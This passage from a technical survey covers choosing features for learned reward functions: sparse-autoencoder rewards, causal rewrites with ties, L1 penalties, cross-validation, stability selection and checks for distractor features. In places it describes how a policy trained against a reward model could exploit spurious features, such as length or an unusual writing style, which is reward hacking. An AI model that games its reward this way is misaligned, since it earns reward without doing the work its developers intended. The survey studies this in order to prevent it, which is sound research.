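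But a feature with a sensible label can still be a distractor. Another feature with a positive weight represents numerical calculation. The texts that activate it include two solutions to what appears to be the same heating problem, one giving 2,508 joules and the other 2,496. They can't both be right, so the feature responds to text that looks like a calculation, whether or not the calculation is correct.

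### Sparse activations and sparse weights

"Sparse" has two meanings here. With sparse activations, each answer uses few features. With sparse weights, the reward as a whole depends on few features. The three methods combine these properties differently:

| Method | Pool | Selection rule | Features the reward can use | Features active for one answer or pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues | 32 per dataset | Clear description, then a significant effect after allowing for length | 32 for prediction, about 9 significant | About 4 |
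| Liu and colleagues | Tens of thousands | Largest difference in how often the feature is active | 256 | All 256 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 65,536 | None beyond the largest activations in each answer | 65,536 | 192 |

Sparse activations make a single reward easy to explain, because the explanation is a sum of 192 terms instead of thousands, but they don't limit what a policy can exploit. A language model trained against SARM could find an unusual writing style that activates a rarely used feature with a positive weight, and the training labels may provide almost no evidence about whether that weight is right. If the weights were sparse, most such features would have a weight of zero and add nothing to the reward.

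None of the three methods puts an L1 penalty on the reward weights. Adding one to SARM would be natural because its reward is already linear in its features, and it might reduce accuracy only slightly, because the size of the pool mattered little. The penalty would still be a poor way to choose among near-duplicate features, which large autoencoders are likely to contain.

Wojtowicz and colleagues limit the weights before fitting them. A language model gives reasons for choosing each option in a sample of pairs, and the researchers condense these reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. They then find the direction in a 4,096-number embedding that best matches each dimension, and fit a person's preferences using only those directions. This works for a person who has made only a few dozen choices, which are far too few to determine 4,096 weights.

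In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, these dimensions predicted new choices significantly better than the same number of random directions. Letting people correct the model's written guesses about them improved the predictions further. However, the language model proposes the dimensions, so they may not cover a person's unusual reason for liking a film.

### Changing one attribute at a time

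If length correlates with quality throughout the data, choosing among existing features can't separate the two. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) changes the data instead. Its method, Crome, divides the attributes of an answer into causal ones, which determine how good the answer is, and spurious ones, which only correlate with quality. Crome needs a list of the causal attributes but not of the spurious ones.

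1. A language model names the causal attributes for a question, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these attributes better or worse, while changing as little else as possible. The label for the new pair follows from the direction of the change.
3. The method takes pairs of answers and attaches them to an unrelated question, with a label saying that the two are equally good.
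4. An ordinary reward model goes through the new pairs, and the researchers keep those on which it is wrong or unsure.
5. The final reward model trains on the original and the new pairs together.

For example, take a long, well-laid-out answer about rice production and a short, plain one. As answers to a question about telescopes, both are useless, so the reward model should learn that length and layout alone earn nothing. For a tie between answers with rewards R₁ and R₂, the loss is

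−½ [log σ(R₁ − R₂) + log σ(R₂ − R₁)]

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Moya and colleagues used ties for the same purpose, but they had to know which details were irrelevant. Crome gets its ties without anyone naming a spurious attribute.

Srivastava and colleagues also analyse a simplified version with yes-or-no attributes. The true reward depends on a few causal attributes and pairs of them, while the learner can also put weight on any spurious attribute. It fits the weights by regression with a limit on their L1 norm. With k causal attributes, ℓ spurious ones and m rewritten pairs, the error in the weights grows roughly in proportion to

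1/k + √(log(k + ℓ)/m)

multiplied by the total size of the smaller true weights that a sparse approximation leaves out. The number of spurious attributes appears only inside a logarithm. With ten causal attributes, going from 100 spurious attributes to 10,000 raises the second term by about 40%.

If a rewrite changes only accuracy, the two answers have the same length, so length can't explain why one is better. This breaks the kind of correlation that led L1 to choose the apple in the corner. But the analysis assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. Real rewrites often break this assumption, since making an answer clearer may also make it longer. Putting the rewritten pairs under unrelated questions is partly meant to correct for that. The actual reward models are also neural networks without an L1 limit, so the theorem explains the idea but doesn't guarantee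 the results.

The next table gives accuracy on the original RewardBench for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. A pairwise model takes both answers as input together, while a Bradley-Terry model scores each one separately.

| Type | Method | Average | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Ordinary | 79.1 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
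| | RRM | 83.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| | Crome | 85.5 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |
| Pairwise | Ordinary | 81.2 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| | RRM | 82.5 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| | Crome | 87.8 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Crome had the best average with both types. Most of its lead over RRM came from safety and, for the pairwise model, also from reasoning. A second benchmark alters answers in ways that shouldn't matter, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Pairwise Crome did better on 21 of the 23 kinds of alteration, although it had never trained on them.

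Crome kept its advantage under some optimisation pressure. When each reward model picked the best of 32 answers, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and the ordinary model's 22% of the time, and the rest were ties. Picking from 32 answers applies much less optimisation pressure than reinforcement learning does.

Every version with some form of tie also beat the version with rewritten pairs alone. Using a weaker language model for the rewrites reduced Crome's lead over RRM on the pairwise average from 5.3 points to 2.6, so a good part of the benefit depends on how well that model recognises quality. As with relevance masks, the model's output partly replaces the judgement of the people who wrote the labels.

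### Splitting the hidden state

Yang and colleagues try to separate relevant from irrelevant information without rewriting any text. Their network splits the hidden state into two parts, and only the first, which they call causal, can affect the reward. A penalty limits how much information this part carries. A decoder has to rebuild the hidden state from both parts, which keeps the network from discarding information. A second predictor predicts people's preferences from the non-causal part, and training changes the network to make those predictions fail.

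They report more accurate rewards and better-trained language models than earlier methods, on both mathematics and dialogue, with less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. In principle, though, the design could still reward length. If longer answers win more often in the training data, length predicts preferences, so the second predictor would push it out of the non-causal part. The decoder still needs length, so it would tend to end up in the part that sets the reward. Only the limit on information works against this, and it can't separate length from accuracy if both predict the labels. Some of the improvement may therefore come from compression rather than from finding causes.

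Another way to divide a reward is a mixture of experts, where the "experts" are parts of a network, not people. ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model that scored 66.5 in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, has separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. A gate weights these scores according to the prompt. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1, so an L1 penalty is the same for any weights and has no effect, as with Englert and colleagues' robot costs. A sparse gate needs a different rule, such as keeping only the largest few weights. Designers often also add a penalty for uneven use, because parts that the gate rarely selects get little training. Even a sparse gate selects features for only one prompt at a time, so the reward may still depend on all of them across prompts.

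### When the labels are the problem

Even if a method finds exactly the features that explain people's choices, developers may not want all of them in the reward.

Movva and colleagues found that the strongest effect on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers to their own prompts, was a dislike of refusals. Refusing lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winning answer was often unsafe. Many of these users did want their harmful requests fulfilled, so refusal isn't a distractor, and no statistical test would remove it as a feature.

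The researchers instead reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on them. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other abilities did not change significantly. Few would object to this outcome, but the new reward reflects what the researchers think LMArena's users should have preferred rather than what they did prefer.

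Sustainability is a different case. In a dataset called Community Alignment, answers that emphasised eco-friendly options were 34 percentage points less likely to win, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that people disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to their questions. A reward model could easily learn to penalise sustainability in general, even when someone asks how to cut their emissions. Developers can remove the feature without overruling anybody, but it would be better to collect pairs in which sustainability is relevant to the question.

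Experts also disagree. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in a dataset that Anthropic collected from paid annotators. If developers mix such datasets, the opposite effects can cancel out, and a selection method may drop a feature that matters a great deal to both groups.

In Community Alignment, annotators differed most over layout. Most preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Giving each annotator their own weight for this feature, based on up to 16 of their conversations, raised the AUC of predictions by as much as 1.1%. Movva and colleagues personalised layout but not political features, because a chatbot that adapts to each user's politics could create an echo chamber.

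## How many features should be kept, and how can the choice be checked?

Every selection method requires the researcher to choose a setting, such as the strength of an L1 penalty, the number of features that pass a filter, the size of a tree or the prior probability that a feature matters. This choice can determine which features are kept. In the example with the apple in the corner, L1 kept all three features at a penalty of 0.5 and only the apple at 0.8.

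### Cross-validation

Most researchers choose the setting by cross-validation. They split the data into, say, ten parts, fit a reward on nine of them and measure how well it predicts the tenth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, average the ten scores, and pick the setting with the best average. The score is usually accuracy or likelihood for preference labels, and the likelihood of the held-out trajectories for demonstrations.

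The held-out data must play no role in the fit, which is easy to get wrong. Tien and colleagues' 52,326 labels came from only 324 trajectories, so if a random tenth of the labels were held out, each trajectory in them would also appear in about 290 training comparisons. It is safer to split the trajectories and use only labels that compare two trajectories from the same part. Feature selection also has to be repeated in every round, using only that round's training data. Otherwise the held-out data help to choose the features, and chance correlations look like real ones. *RobustModelMaker* (2026), a tool for scientific data, includes this precaution.

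Chetverikov, Liao and Chernozhukov (2016), in *On Cross-Validated Lasso*, proved that choosing an L1 penalty by cross-validation gives nearly the best possible predictions under fairly general conditions. But the penalty that gives the best predictions is usually too weak to remove the distractors.

Suppose the 30 jet features are uncorrelated and an expert gives trajectories noisy scores that depend strongly on only four of them. A penalty strong enough to remove the 26 distractors also shrinks the four relevant weights. The penalty that predicts best is about equal to the standard error of a weight, and it leaves about eight distractors in the reward. Doubling it leaves about one but raises the avoidable part of the squared prediction error by nearly 80%. *Leave-one-out cross-validation is risk consistent for lasso* (2012) cites an earlier proof that tuning for prediction does not reliably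 find the right set of features, even when they are uncorrelated.

Cross-validation can keep features that have no link with the outcome. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) used real data on 4,088 genes and vitamin production in 115 bacterial samples. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which destroyed any link between those genes and vitamin production. The model chosen by cross-validation still included 14 of the shuffled genes.

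A common rule is to keep the smallest feature set whose held-out score is within one standard error of the best. This removes some distractors that were selected by chance. It does not help with a distractor like the angular velocity in Tien and colleagues' Reacher task, which also correlates with the labels in the held-out data.

### Adding a charge for complexity

*Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to choose between feature sets without held-out data. Structural risk minimisation adds a penalty for complexity to each set's error on the demonstrations and picks the set with the lowest total.

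If the expert is optimal for a reward, small changes to the policy can't improve the return, so the gradient of the return with respect to the policy's parameters is zero. Qu and colleagues base their measure of error on this gradient. They estimate it from each demonstration and look for the weights that make its average size smallest. They don't have to solve the control problem again for each reward, but they do have to know the form of the expert's policy.

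The charge comes from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the rewards in a set can match random plus and minus signs attached to the data. A set that can match random signs can also fit noise. For a linear reward, Qu and colleagues require weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. If each feature's largest size is about the same at every step, the total is

score = average gradient size + (C/√M) × (Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_q)

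where M is the number of demonstrations, Φₚ is the largest size of feature p in the data, and C depends on the policy, the length of the trajectories and the discount factor. With high probability, the expected error on new demonstrations from the same source is below this score plus a term that is the same for every feature set. Ranking the sets by score therefore ranks them by their guaranteed error.

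Take three nested feature sets with errors of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.19, feature sizes that add up to 2, 4 and 10, and C = 1. The best choice depends on how much data there is:

| Demonstrations | Small set | Medium set | Large set | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 2.19 | Small |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.19 | Medium |
| 1,000,000 | 0.502 | 0.204 | 0.200 | Large |

Qu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated linear system with a quadratic reward, using 1,000 demonstrations of 50 steps and five nested feature sets. The first set contained only the raw states and actions, the second added products of states, the third added products of actions, and the last two added cubic terms. The third set was the smallest that could represent the true reward. Averaged over 50 runs, the error fell until the third set and then levelled off, while the penalty for larger sets kept rising,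 so the third set had the lowest total. In a few runs, the method chose one of the two smaller sets.

This is a sensible way to decide how far to expand a polynomial pool, but it is much less useful for finding individual distractors, because someone has to list the sets first and 405 candidates have too many subsets to list. The penalty also seems too large for large pools. When the weights sum to 1, standard bounds on Rademacher complexity grow only with the logarithm of the number of features, whereas this penalty grows with the sum of the features' sizes.

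Another problem is that the sizes depend on units and on what happened in the data. If a wrist turned slowly in every demonstration, its speed adds almost nothing to the penalty, even if the motor can turn it 20 times as fast. The experiment didn't include a feature like this, and it didn't compare the method with cross-validation.

### Keeping what recurs

Stability selection, the method that Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed in the gene study, asks whether the same features would be chosen again from different data. It works with any selection method:

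1. Draw a random half of the demonstrations.
2. Run the selection on that half, and let it choose about q features.
3. Repeat this about 100 times, with a new half each time.
4. Keep the features chosen in at least a share π of the halves, for example 90%.

Under two assumptions, the expected number of distractors among the features kept is at most

q² / ((2π − 1) p)

where p is the number of candidates. For the Ant's 405 quadratic features, with 20 chosen each time and a 90% threshold, this is 400/(0.8 × 405), or about 1.2.

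The bound is easiest to derive when the halves are drawn in pairs, with no overlap within a pair. If the method does no worse than random guessing and every distractor is equally likely to be chosen, the chance that a given distractor is chosen on one half is at most 20/405, or about 4.9%. The chance that it is chosen on both halves of a pair is at most the square of that, about 0.24%. A feature chosen in 90% of all halves is missing from at most 10% of them, so it must be chosen on both halves of at least 80% of the pairs. By Markov's inequality, the chance that this happens for a given distractor is at most 0.24%/0.8, or about 0.3%. Multiplying by 405 bounds the expected number of such distractors at about 1.2.

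| Candidates | Chosen on each half | Threshold | Expected false selections, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 | 20 | 90% | 1.2 |
| 405 | 20 | 60% | 4.9 |
| 405 | 10 | 90% | 0.3 |
| 30 | 10 | 90% | 4.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 60% | 10 |

The last row is useless because it allows ten false selections from eight features. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which applies the method to genetic sequences, gives the same warning about pools of around ten candidates. Choosing very few features each time improves the bound, but q has to be large enough for all the relevant features to be selected, which *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) gives as the main rule for setting q.

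The amount of computation needed depends on the selection method. Baimukashev and colleagues used 50 million simulation steps for an IRL fit, so 100 fits would take five billion steps. Their filter needs no reinforcement learning and could easily be run 100 times.

No published work appears to use stability selection in reward inference. The closest method is in *Sequential Knockoffs for Variable Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), where the learner observes the rewards. Ma and colleagues give every variable a knockoff, an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other variables but no effect on the reward, and keep variables that score clearly above their copies. Because neighbouring steps of a trajectory are similar, they split the data into subsets whose steps are far apart in time and take a majority vote across the subsets. On sepsis records,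 this cut 47 variables to three, and the resulting policy had an estimated return of 0.31, compared with −2.34 for a policy using all 47. But the method also keeps variables that merely predict future rewards, so it doesn't identify which ones an expert cares about.

### When the wrong feature recurs

In a real pool, some distractors are more likely to be chosen than others, which violates the bound's assumption that all are equally likely. In a polynomial pool, for example, a distractor that shares variables with a relevant feature is much more likely to be chosen than one that doesn't. Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, proved a version of the bound without this assumption. Their version instead limits how many features with a low chance of selection are kept, whether or not they are relevant, so it doesn't cover distractors that the method frequently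 selects.

The apple in the corner is such a distractor. With plenty of data and a weak penalty, L1 selects it on every half, so it passes any threshold. In *2D Stability Selection*, Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2026) simulated a similar case with 100 observations, 1,000 candidates and five relevant features. L1 selected ten correlated distractors on 47% of the halves on average, almost as often as the four weaker relevant features (56%).

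They found that adding random noise to the feature values before each fit reduced the distractors to 9% at a moderate noise level. On average, the noise acts like the L2 part of an elastic net, and an ordinary elastic net worked as well in their simulations. Neither method would help with the apple in the corner, which remains selected at every setting that keeps the laptop and the person.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's randomised L1, which changes each feature's penalty at random in every fit, solves that example. Suppose it doubles each penalty with probability one half. With unlimited data and a weak penalty, L1 then drops the apple only when the apple's penalty is doubled and at least one of the other two penalties is not. That happens in three cases out of eight, so the apple is selected 62.5% of the time. The laptop and the person are selected every time, so a 90% threshold keeps only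 the right two features.

Near-duplicate features have the opposite problem. If the apple is right beside the laptop, L1 selects each of them on about half of the samples, so neither reaches the threshold. When Faletto and Bien simulated ten close proxies for one important quantity, many features with weaker effects were selected more often than any proxy. A low selection frequency is therefore weak evidence that a feature doesn't matter. Faletto and Bien recommend counting how often at least one member of a group is selected. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) warns that this can still mislead if the groups are wrong.

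### Tests beyond the training data

Cross-validation, complexity penalties and stability selection all use data from one source, so they can't separate features that always change together in that data. Other tests can, but each fails to detect some errors.

One check is to optimise the reward in simulation and watch the resulting behaviour, which would expose the coffee robot's spinning wrist. Another is to compare the policy's feature totals with the expert's, including totals for the features that selection discarded. Large gaps show which features to investigate. However, a weak optimiser may miss an exploit, and the simulated scenes may contain the same correlations as the data.

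If someone knows that a feature should not matter, they can test the reward without training a policy by changing that feature and checking whether the reward changes. For a linear reward, it is enough to multiply each weight by the range the feature can physically reach, which would single out the coffee robot's wrist speed. For a neural network, the changes should also be much larger than the small ones Masked IRL uses in training. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) used hand-made transitions in grid worlds to show that a reward had learned the wrong rule, but it notes that such tests can't directly predict how a policy will behave. For text, the change can be a paraphrase. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) found that reward models often reverse their preferences when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.

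Testing the reward in situations where a correlation is broken is a better check. In a set of simulated robot tasks, Hwang and colleagues found that accuracy on such tests had a correlation of 0.92 with the success of the resulting policies, much higher than for ordinary test accuracy. But they knew which correlation to break. A test with the apple moved away from the laptop does not check how the reward treats wrist speed.

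The expert can also look at the chosen features. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) lists several ways to present them: all the features with their weights, only the most important ones, or a few broader concepts that combine them. An expert can spot a weight with the wrong sign or notice that something is missing. Few people could judge a cubic term, so it may be better to show behaviour instead of features. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, generate pairs of contrasting trajectories with their rewards. The pairs helped a model used in place of a person to predict the reward, though not perfectly, and the study didn't test them on people.

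Missing features need a separate check. *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions* (Bečanović, Miller and colleagues, 2022) measures the distance from a demonstration to the nearest trajectory that is optimal under some weighting of the features. Suppose a person puts down a cup, and the only features are the squared distances to the sink and to the kettle. Every weighting that favours closeness to both puts the cup on the straight line between them. If the person puts it 30 centimetres to one side, no such weighting explains the choice, so a feature is missing. The distance is evidence of a missing feature only if it is larger than the measurement error. A small distance is weak evidence that nothing is missing, since a large enough set of features can fit almost any demonstration.

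### A procedure for a large pool and few demonstrations

Suppose there are 405 candidate features and 150 demonstrations. The steps that take the least effort come first, so that the expert spends time only on questions that can't be answered from the data. With only ten demonstrations, each half would contain five and hardly any features would recur, so the expert should shorten the list before step 3.

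1. Set aside the demonstrations from one or two unusual kinds of scene. Don't use them until the last step.
2. Standardise the features over varied trajectories, including bad ones, and group those that are nearly identical.
3. Simulate an expert with known weights and check that the selection method recovers them. *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking* (2021) did this for walking and added incorrect features on purpose, because nobody knows a real person's true ones.
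4. Run a filter or randomised L1 on 50 pairs of halves. Choosing 18 features each time brings the bound down to one false selection at a 90% threshold. Keep the groups that pass, and list those between 50% and 90% as doubtful.
5. Fit a reward to the features kept, then add the doubtful groups one at a time. Keep an addition only if it improves the cross-validated score by more than one standard error.
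6. Check whether any weighting of these features comes close to reproducing the demonstrations. If none does, ask the expert what is missing and return to step 2.
7. Multiply each weight by the feature's reachable range, and investigate any feature that could dominate the reward.
8. Optimise the reward in simulation for as long as the real system will, and watch what the policy does.
9. Show the expert the behaviour together with the kept and doubtful features. Ask about pairs that the data can't separate.
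10. Test the reward on the scenes from step 1. If it fails, collect demonstrations in which the suspected features differ. The next version needs new test scenes.
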